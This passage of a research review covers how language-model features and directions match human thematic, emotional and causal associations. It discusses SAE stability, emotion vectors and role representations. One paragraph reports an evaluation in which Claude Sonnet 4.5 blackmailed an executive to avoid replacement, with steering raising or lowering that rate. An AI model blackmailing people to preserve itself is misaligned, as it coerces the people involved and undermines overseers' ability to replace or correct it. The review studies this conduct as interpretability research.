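Most of this evidence from language models comes from SAEs, whose features can vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two training runs of a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. If each feature in a pair had an independent 30% chance of reappearing in another run, both would reappear 9% of the time.

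Smaller dictionaries can be more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature counted as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and on average this happened in about 75% of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

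| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature strengths | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK, a fixed number of active features | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable type of SAE also reconstructs the model's activity least well. More training does not remove all the instability. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

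Unstable features seem to matter less for thematic links. About 39% of their labels mention fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features, whose labels more often describe phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features also harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions less, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which label scores do not. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable.

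Unstable features can still reflect a consistent underlying structure. In artificial data with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane and left 80 others free to point anywhere. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. A plane can be divided into directions in many ways, so different runs can find the same plane but different features within it. In GPT-2, the spaces spanned by unstable features were also similar across runs. Similarly, a circle of months might recur across runs while the individual SAE features change.

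This would make groups a better unit of study than single features, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of several settings and measured each feature's crowding, defined as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. They had expected isolated features to be more stable, since each run would be forced to find them. Matched features also tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they did not match merely because they lay in a dense region.

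If the crowded regions are thematic clusters, related features should reappear more often than the 9% calculation suggests. But Lim and colleagues did not examine what the crowded features represent or check that they had the same neighbours in each run. Stability also depended heavily on the SAE's settings. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, but with 256 only 3% were. Most features in the SAE with 256 hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

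Even if two features each have a match in another run, the overlap between them can change. A feature and its match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If two features overlap at 0.4 and one moves by that much in another run, their new overlap could be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.93. A study of thematic pairs should therefore measure each pair's overlap again in the other run, as well as look for a match for each feature. The runs should also have independent initializations. *Aligned Training* (2026), which presents a method for making SAEs agree more closely across runs, attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, to a shared initialization.

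Even with a fixed SAE, the set of active features can change considerably when the wording changes. Bolik and colleagues gave models sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added one to five compatible adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the features that had been active on the noun.

Some of this information remains elsewhere in the model. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Most of these were close to zero on the noun, not strongly negative, so the adjective seems to have removed their signal without reversing it. Counts of joint firing would still miss these features, as they miss features with low sensitivity. Two related features might therefore fire together in a plain sentence but not in a more detailed description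 of the same scene.

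## Affective association: model directions compared with human ratings

Psychologists have collected ratings of how pleasant, strong or exciting people find thousands of words. Researchers can compare a model's directions with these ratings without relying on labels or on another language model as the judge. The evidence for a match is strongest here, although most of it concerns directions that researchers built from human concepts, not features that they found first and then tried to interpret.

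### The semantic differential

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as good–bad, soft–hard and fast–slow. Many of the scales do not literally apply to the words, so the ratings capture connotation as well as fact.

As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, the ratings turned out to be much simpler than the number of scales suggests. Things that people call soft they also tend to call kind, and things they call strong they tend to call big. Three dimensions capture most of the variation across dozens of scales:

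- evaluation, from bad to good
- potency, from weak to strong
- activity, from passive to active

Similar dimensions appeared in many countries and cultural groups. Emotion researchers use the closely related dimensions of valence (how pleasant something is), arousal (how intense or agitating it is) and sometimes dominance (how much control it involves).

These dimensions make affective association measurable. Most people would presumably rate both a cobra and a burglar as bad, strong and active, so the two would be close together on all three.

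### Axes built from antonyms

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure inside language models. Their human data come from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on a set of scales. The words and 20 of the scales come from a 1958 survey, whose scales were chosen to cover as much of the range of meaning as possible. The newer survey added social scales such as equal–unequal. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, which left 32. Each word received about 24 ratings on each scale.

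They then built a matching set of measurements from the Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B models:

1. They gave the model four short prompts about each word, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activation vectors over all the tokens and prompts. The vectors came from a layer about 30% of the way through the smaller model and 50% of the way through the larger one.
2. For each scale they chose ten pairs of antonyms. The list for good–bad includes "great" and "terrible", for example. They computed a vector for every antonym in the same way, subtracted the negative word's vector from the positive one's, and averaged the ten differences:

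   axis = (1/10) Σ (positive antonym − negative antonym)

3. They projected each of the 360 words onto each axis, which gives the word a position between the two opposites.

Words such as "great" and "terrible" differ in spelling, frequency and typical context as well as in goodness. Averaging over ten pairs should partly cancel those other differences. The survey ratings are not used to build the axes.

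The words' positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale. The correlations ranged from a little above 0.3 to above 0.8, so the model's axis accounts for about 10% of the variation in people's ratings on the worst scale and about two thirds on the best. The match was slightly closer in the smaller model. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

The angles between the axes are more relevant to the link between concepts. If people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as soft, the beautiful–ugly and soft–hard axes should overlap in the model, and they do. Across all pairs of axes, cosine similarity closely followed the correlation between the corresponding survey scales. Kozlowski and colleagues had found the same pattern in token embeddings, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures in Gemma 3 12B.

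Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If the axes were all at right angles to one another, three components would account for 3/32 of the variance, or about 9%.

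The 9% baseline is rather low. In the 3B model's 3,072 dimensions, 32 random directions would overlap slightly by chance, which would raise the share of the first three components to about 11%. Activation vectors also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so axes built from randomly paired words might share a good deal of variance too. Kozlowski and Boutyline do not report a comparison with such axes. This shared variance could account for part of the gap between 9% and 45%, but it would not explain why the overlaps follow the human correlations.

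Evaluation is also much easier to find than the other two dimensions. Canonical correlation analysis showed that the first three components in the models span a space close to the corresponding space in the survey, but this method can rotate both spaces to find the best agreement. When Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the components one by one, only the first, evaluation, matched closely. In the earlier study of token embeddings, the second component in the Gemma 3 models was what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", rather than potency. It ran from words such as "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The third corresponded approximately to activity.

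### Steering one axis and measuring the others

To find out whether the overlaps matter for what a model writes, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked it to choose between the two ends of a scale. It might have to decide, for instance, whether it associates "piano" more with soft or with hard. They then repeated the question while moving the activation vector for "piano" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly:

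w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

Here w is the word's activation vector, ‖w‖ is its length, and f is the axis scaled to length 1. They changed only the word's own tokens, not the token from which the model predicts its answer. The intervention therefore had to work through the model's representation of the piano, rather than by directly making it output "soft".

Steering "piano" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it soft. Across all pairs of axes, the size and direction of these side effects on other scales closely followed the cosine similarity between the axes. The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but the effects on the steered scale itself were also smaller, by a factor of roughly ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its axes are more independent. However, its axes seem somewhat less entangled, since the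 first three components account for 33% of the variance, compared with 45% in the smaller model.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of emotion in a single model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write about 205,000 short stories, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They averaged the model's activation vectors over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all the emotions. Finally, they removed from the resulting vectors the directions that accounted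 for half the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text, because these could reflect differences unrelated to emotion.

Several checks suggest that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional vocabulary. In one check, two versions of a message about a painkiller differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and the writer reported feeling great in both. The "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

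Emotions that people consider similar had similar vectors. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, one contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The vectors for opposite emotions, such as joy and sadness, had negative cosine similarities. The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones.

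For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. With so few words, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal. The two components also leave out nearly 60% of the variance, which includes differences such as that between guilt and grief.

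Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model of the same stories, or even of the emotion words alone, might show something similar, and they treat the result as a check that the vectors make sense. The token-embedding study supports this expectation, since it found evaluation before the first layer had processed any context. This affective structure may therefore come largely from the statistics of text, as the circle of months seems to. That origin does not make the structure less human, but it can make overlap due to affect hard to distinguish from overlap due to shared contexts.

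Emotion words are not ideal for separating affective association from taxonomic similarity. "Joy" and "excitement" share a feeling, but they also belong to the same category and are almost synonyms, so their closeness could be taxonomic. The 360 words in the survey are a better test because they come from many categories. In the human ratings, "fraud" and "thief" were at the bad end of the evaluation component, and "graceful" and "peace" were at the good end. A direction that puts words this different in the right order can hardly be tracking a single category.

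### Effects on preferences and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined whether emotion vectors influence a model's stated choices. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, using the rating system known from chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

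The researchers then steered half of the activities with one emotion vector at a time and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" to the tokens describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with that vector's previously measured correlation with the model's preferences. The vectors therefore influence the preferences as well as correlating with them. It is unclear whether steering changes how much the model favours an activity or which activity it represents, since a description with added hostility may come to resemble a description of something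 hostile.

An emotion's valence is also not enough to predict how its vector will affect behaviour. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so in 22% of runs. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount towards "calm" reduced it to zero. But steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, although their valences are opposite. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail only up to a certain strength, because at high strengths the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten.

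Searching for pairs of directions with high cosine similarity can miss directions that represent the same emotion. In dialogues, the model has one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The two sets have nearly the same internal arrangement, with joy close to excitement and far from grief. But the directions for a speaker's sadness and a listener's sadness are almost at right angles, so their cosine similarity is near zero even though both represent sadness.

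### A probe that failed on natural text

The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, but the mood of earlier text also affects them. When earlier text says a user's marriage is going badly rather than well, the "happy" vector is less active in later layers on an identical sentence about the couple's anniversary party. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to know whether the model also keeps a lasting record of how a character feels, including when the character hides it or talks about something else.

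The researchers generated dialogues in which a preamble stated a character's emotion, then trained a classifier to identify that emotion from activations during the character's turns. With 15 emotions to choose from, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues, the classifier was right 39% of the time when a character discussed a neutral topic without expressing their emotion, and 71–83% in the other four conditions.

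In a large collection of natural documents, however, the passages that most strongly activated the classifier's directions did so only weakly and had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably stores it in a nonlinear form or retrieves it from earlier tokens when needed.

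The held-out dialogues came from the same process as the training dialogues, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Any study that uses texts written to match a human concept runs this risk, because the texts may differ in other ways that let a classifier succeed without finding the concept. The classifier failed when checked on natural documents, but the 171 emotion vectors passed, responding most strongly to text that illustrated the right emotion.

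### Replications in open models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction for two much smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
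|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers somewhat inflates these figures, but valence clearly replicates. The arousal correlation depends mostly on the source of the stories. Gemma's stories more than doubled it in Apertus and nearly doubled it in Gemma 4, which suggests they contain clearer signs of intensity. A weak match with a human dimension may therefore come from the texts rather than the model, and so may a strong match, because the author of the stories may have put the human structure into them.

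The direction for valence changed with depth. In Gemma 4, the first component, the direction along which the emotions varied most, stopped tracking valence about 40% of the way through the network. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little from layer to layer, so the model probably still represented valence after that point, but along a different direction. Van der Ben and colleagues found little agreement between the valence directions at different depths in Apertus. They did not steer either model, so it is still unknown whether these directions affect the output.

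Other groups have found similar structure with different methods. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) arranged emotions on a two-dimensional map for each layer and compared the map with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was statistically significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared emotion directions from machine-written sentences with those from eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, German plays and Hindi short stories. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model, so the directions are unlikely to be an artefact of machine-written text.

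### SAE features that track human ratings

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAE features in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, whereas the directions so far are averages or differences that researchers computed for a chosen concept. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten words that people associate with it and collected every feature that fired on any of them. They did this separately in English and Chinese, then used the features to predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words.

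Features in both the English and the Chinese set predicted the ratings significantly better than features in neither set, and about as well as the whole dictionary. Predictions were more accurate for valence than for arousal. However, the selection is very broad. With one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the English set contained 8,249 features, about half of the dictionary. The excluded half may include many features that rarely fire on single words, such as features for punctuation or computer code, which would predict any word rating poorly. A fairer comparison would use an equally large set of features chosen from words with no emotional content.

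In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) took a more selective approach as part of a larger study of abstract concepts. They first compared 21 language models with people on two kinds of task. In the rating task, a model scores how strongly it relates a noun to each of 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. In the naming task, it lists the first few properties or situations it associates with the noun, such as "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" for "sympathy". Another language model then sorts the answers into categories such as sensory experience, internal states and emotion, social situations, and purely verbal association.

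| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Agreement between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Naming properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Naming properties of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The models were much better at reproducing human ratings than at naming the kinds of properties that people name. They gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states and emotions than people did. On the 93 words that appeared in both the rating task and the first naming task, the average model reached 78% of the human level for ratings and 32% for named properties, so different word lists do not explain the gap. Translation does not explain it either. People in the first naming study responded to German words, but the second study used English words and gave nearly the same result.

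Chlapanis and colleagues then searched for SAE features that track the ratings in Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They wrote sentences with the last word missing and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns from one category, such as social nouns. Next, they measured how active the candidates were on the nouns from the rating task. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings, and sometimes it matched those ratings more closely than the model's own explicit ratings did.

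Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, but not by nearly enough to explain them. With 751 nouns, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.15. Steering Gemma 3 4B with the best features also had the expected effect. For example, the feature for internal states raised the share of named properties in that category by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory because it covers two models from one family.

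Chlapanis and colleagues report that most of the best-matching features have no obvious meaning, despite their high correlations with human ratings, and that some also respond to words well outside the dimension they track. Among the features they could inspect on Neuronpedia, the one that best matched ratings for internal states had a fitting label about emotional and motivational states, but the one that best matched ratings for time had a label about advantages and setbacks. A feature can thus rank words much as people do on a scale without representing that scale, and a label based on the correlation would then be misleading.

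### What concept-first evidence can show

Almost all of these results come from concept-first studies. Critics can reasonably object that a search for scales and emotions chosen in advance will find human structure wherever a model has any, but cannot show how much of the model is structured differently.

The numbers support the objection. In the 3B model, 32 axes can span at most 32 of 3,072 dimensions, or about 1%. The first three components account for 45% of the variance among those 32 axes, not of the variance in the model's activity. If the model also had 10,000 features that nobody could interpret and that had little to do with the 360 words, the correlations with human ratings, the principal components and the spillovers would all be the same. Wu and colleagues' results illustrate the problem with real features. Adding the rest of the dictionary did not improve the predictions of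 human ratings, but that does not show what the added features represent or whether anyone could interpret them.

The results are still informative despite this objection, because these studies could have failed and sometimes did. Potency did not appear as a separate component, arousal was weak with one set of stories, and the classifier for lasting emotions failed on natural text. Valence, or evaluation, has passed nearly every test in models from several developers.

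Defenders can also point out that the method did not build in the links between concepts. Choosing antonyms for beautiful–ugly determines what that axis is about, but not its angle to soft–hard, and a space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for the two to be at right angles. Yet the overlaps between axes follow the correlations in a survey that was not used to build the axes, and steering a word along one axis changes the model's answers about another.

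Part of this reply is weaker than it sounds, because spillovers in proportion to the overlap are more or less what geometry predicts if the model uses both directions when it answers. The same is true of the interventions in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. The more informative findings are that the model uses these directions and that their overlaps match human associations.

There is also some doubt about what overlaps. An axis built from antonyms captures everything that the positive words share, and most words for beauty and kindness are also simply positive. Suppose the model has three features at right angles, one for goodness, one for beauty and one for kindness, and that each axis is a mixture:

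beautiful–ugly = 0.6 × goodness + 0.8 × beauty

kind–cruel = 0.6 × goodness + 0.8 × kindness

The cosine similarity of the two axes is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and steering along one would also affect the other, although none of the features interfere. People would still recognise the link, but it would come from a shared component rather than an overlap between separate features. Kozlowski and colleagues' experiments with token embeddings partly test this. They applied whitening, which removes much of the overlap between directions by evening out how strongly words vary along each. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. The shared part therefore contains information about how people see the words, but most of the match remains without it. A more precise test would remove only the evaluation direction and check whether the remaining overlaps still follow the survey.

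These findings are compatible with the low share of recognisable links that Gong and colleagues found, because their search would have missed most of this structure. They required an interference above 0.4, whereas many of the related axes in Gemma 3 12B's embeddings had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3. They also excluded negative overlaps, such as the one between joy and sadness. However, evidence about weak overlaps between well-chosen concepts does little to explain strong overlaps between features that look unrelated. It isn't enough to determine, for example, whether a shared mood links the features for Beethoven and frustration. Projecting both directions onto a valence axis would be a simple first check.

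## Causal association: events, roles and relations between concepts

Researchers have tested causal links between features far less than thematic or affective ones. Texts about viruses often mention fever, just as texts about doctors often mention hospitals, so a model that learned only which words share a context would connect both pairs. An overlap between the features for viruses and fevers is therefore no evidence that the model represents one as the cause of the other. Such evidence would have to show that the model represents the direction of the link, since viruses cause fevers and not the reverse.

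### Why overlap has no direction

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if it is 0.4 for virus–fever, it is also 0.4 for fever–virus. The co-activation scores that Li and colleagues compared are symmetric too.

Some measures do change when the pair is reversed, but the change doesn't indicate which concept causes the other. Suppose a virus feature fires in 1,000 passages, a fever feature in 200, and both in 100. Half of the fever passages then involve a virus, while a tenth of the virus passages involve a fever. These fractions differ because the virus feature fires more often, and they would be the same for a doctor feature and a hospital feature with those counts.

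The difference between two directions is more promising, because it changes sign when the pair is reversed. If fever − virus, fire − spark and many similar differences pointed roughly the same way, that shared direction might represent the step from cause to effect, much as one direction seems to represent gender in the "king" and "queen" example. A single pair isn't enough evidence for this, because any two features have a difference, whether or not one causes the other.

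People also treat causation and association differently. Fenker, Waldmann and Holyoak (2005), in *Accessing causal relations in semantic memory*, showed participants words for a cause and its effect, such as "spark" and "fire", one after the other. Participants recognised the causal relation faster when the cause came first, but the order made no such difference when they were asked only whether the words were associated. A symmetric measure of overlap is therefore closer to a judgement of association than to one of causation.

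### Who did what to whom

Sentences about one person acting on another offer a simpler test of direction. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, studied what linguists call thematic roles, mainly the agent who acts and the patient who is acted upon. Despite the name, these are different from thematic relations such as doctor and hospital. The researchers wrote 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with four variants:

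| Variant | Who saves whom | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive |
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Passive |

In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the activation vector for the whole sentence "The lawyer saved the author" was closer, by cosine similarity, to the vector for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the vector for "The author was saved by the lawyer". Ratings from 117 people showed the opposite pattern.

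Shared words also had a strong effect in the models. "The attorney rescued the writer" has the same roles and grammar as the original, but in the models it was less similar to the original than either variant that reused the original words. People rated "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the words and grammar but reverses the roles, as no more similar to the original than the variant that differed in every respect.

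Overall similarity could hide role information held by a small group of neurons, so Denning and colleagues looked for it directly. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 constructions such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They then trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, and tested them on constructions left out of training. Classifiers that used activation vectors as input were mostly less than 60% accurate (guessing would give 50%). The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions tested.

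The clearest role information was in BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. A classifier using one head reached 79% accuracy. In that head, the verb and the object being given both attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most constructions. The attention test covered only BERT because the method requires attending to later words, which the other three models cannot do.

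If other models also track roles mainly through attention, searching for overlapping feature directions would miss much of what they represent about who acts on whom. However, the four models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with human ratings on current models. Denning and colleagues also deliberately excluded models trained on human feedback, a group that includes most chatbots.

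In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings. They then froze the trained layers and adapted only the token embeddings and a simple output layer to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. The models scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 24 to 26 for networks whose frozen layers were random, so ordinary language training had taught them something about roles. Neurons that preferred the same role, such as agent or place, also tended to be active together, especially in later layers, but this doesn't link an agent to what it brings about.

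*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses pairs of sentences that differ in a role to trace how models process roles. It attributes 89–94% of the effect to circuits of at most 28 components. This suggests that role processing is quite concentrated, which fits the finding that it has little influence on the similarity of whole activation vectors.

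### Components for concepts and relations

"Capital of" and "past tense of" have a direction too, and there is better evidence about how models represent such relations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 2B by when they fire:

1. They gave the model a short prompt with three examples and an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five most active on any token.
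2. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their strengths across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9.
3. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. The remaining features formed separate connected groups, which they call components.
4. They switched off each component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect.

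For the China prompt, one influential component represented China and another represented capital cities. Switching off the China component made the model predict other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. Further tests used differently worded questions and replaced one component with another by switching off the first and strengthening the second. In a question about China's capital, replacing the China component with one for Nigeria produced "Abuja", and replacing the capital component with one for language produced "Chinese". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

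| Component replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers selected the components partly by hand and chose the steering strength with the highest success rate. For country concepts, doubling that strength reduced success from 96% to 54%. Replacing the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses. The components did better than the single most influential feature, which had success rates of 83% for countries, 83% for country relations and 75% for both together. One feature can therefore account for much of the effect.

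The labels were much less consistent than the components' effects. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. Some components for "beautiful" included features labelled as about Scotland, and some for translation languages had labels about programming. Yet the 96% is an average over ten target countries, so even if the other nine never failed, steering with the Spain component succeeded more than half the time.

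Deng and colleagues take the odd labels as a sign that SAE features are still somewhat polysemantic. Poor labelling could also explain them. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) followed a feature for panic through six layers of GPT-2 Small. Each version had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the next, but the labels ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words for a sense of urgency or crisis. Under either explanation, searching the labels for "Spain" would have missed features that affect the model's answers about Spain.

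The panic example also suggests that a China component may largely consist of the same information passed from layer to layer, since features with a correlation above 0.9 must fire on nearly the same tokens. The method would not connect a cause to its effect if each feature fired only on its own word. In a 30-token prompt that mentions "virus" once and "fever" once, the correlation between two such features would be about −0.03.

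In the title, "causal" refers to effects on the model's output. Deng and colleagues call a component causal if switching it off changes the predictions systematically and far more than switching off other components does. None of the relations they tested, such as the one between China and its capital, Beijing, is itself a relation between cause and effect. Their method could be extended to prompts about the effect of a spark or a virus, which might reveal a component for that relation.

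### Causal direction in hidden states

The closest evidence that models represent the direction of a cause comes from whole activation vectors, also called hidden states. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models short stories followed by yes-or-no questions about what causes what. Some stories contradict common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear classifier to read the correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, using only stories that agree with common sense. On 80 stories that contradict it, the classifier was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right 35–53% of the time.

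Each question had a partner with cause and effect swapped, so recognising that two things go together was not enough to answer both. However, Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct answer partly coincided with the question's format, so they rely more on a smaller test that compares direct causes with cases where a third factor causes both events or the events merely occur together. On 24 stories of each type, neither the classifier for Qwen2.5-14B nor the model itself made any mistakes.

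This is good evidence that a model can track a causal direction the text has just described. But the classifier may have depended on the wording. When trained on one of five phrasings and tested on another, it averaged only 67% accuracy. Leaving two types of story out of the training reduced accuracy on one of them to 8%. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model's stored features for viruses and fevers have a causal link, because the stories supply the causal information.

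Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, come closer to linking individual features. They trained a small SAE on reasoning questions given to GPT-2 Medium, took the 64 most frequently active features, and fitted a graph of arrows between them. To fit the graph, they predicted each feature's strength as a weighted sum of the others, penalizing arrows that form a loop.

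The arrows need not point from cause to effect, even if the features have perfect labels. For two features with strengths x and y, the smallest total squared errors are:

arrow from x to y: Σx² + Σy² − (Σxy)² / Σx²

arrow from y to x: Σx² + Σy² − (Σxy)² / Σy²

The first error is smaller whenever Σx² is less than Σy², so, ignoring a small penalty on the weights, the arrow points towards the feature with the larger sum of squares. If that sum is 100 for the virus feature and 400 for the fever feature, the arrow runs from virus to fever, and swapping the two values would reverse it.

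Meherab and colleagues report that changing features with many outgoing arrows in their graph had 5.7 times the effect of changing random ones. But they calculated these effects with the fitted equations and never changed anything inside GPT-2. All 64 features also come from the same layer, so they can't influence one another. The graph may be a useful summary of which features vary together, but it is not evidence of causal links between concepts. The researchers also didn't compare it with causal links that people recognise.

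*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) examines embeddings of events from two familiar sequences, the story of Cinderella and a daily routine. Events from the same sequence lay close together, although classifiers could learn nearly perpendicular directions that separated them. Closeness therefore shows that events belong to the same sequence, but not which event leads to which. Language models' predictions are also an uncertain guide to what they know about events, since *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the models do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones.

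### How to test for causal links between features

No published study seems to have sorted co-active features by whether one represents a cause of the other. Gong and colleagues did not count relation types in their large annotation. The tools for such a study exist, however. Balcells and colleagues set a feature in one layer to zero and measured the change in a feature in the next layer. The correlation between the two features only weakly predicted the size of this effect, so co-activation is a poor substitute for the intervention.

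A test of causal association could apply the same intervention in both directions:

1. Collect pairs that people judge to be cause and effect, such as virus and fever, and control pairs that merely share a scene, such as doctor and hospital. Match the two sets for word frequency and for how often the words appear together.
2. For each concept, find one feature in an earlier layer and one in a later layer.
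3. In texts that mention the virus first, set the early virus feature to zero and measure how much the late fever feature weakens. In texts that mention the fever first, do the reverse. Both kinds of text are necessary because these models read from left to right, so only the earlier word can influence the later one.
4. Subtract the second effect from the first:

   D = E(virus → fever) − E(fever → virus)

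5. Compare the average D for causal pairs with the average for controls in the same sentence patterns.

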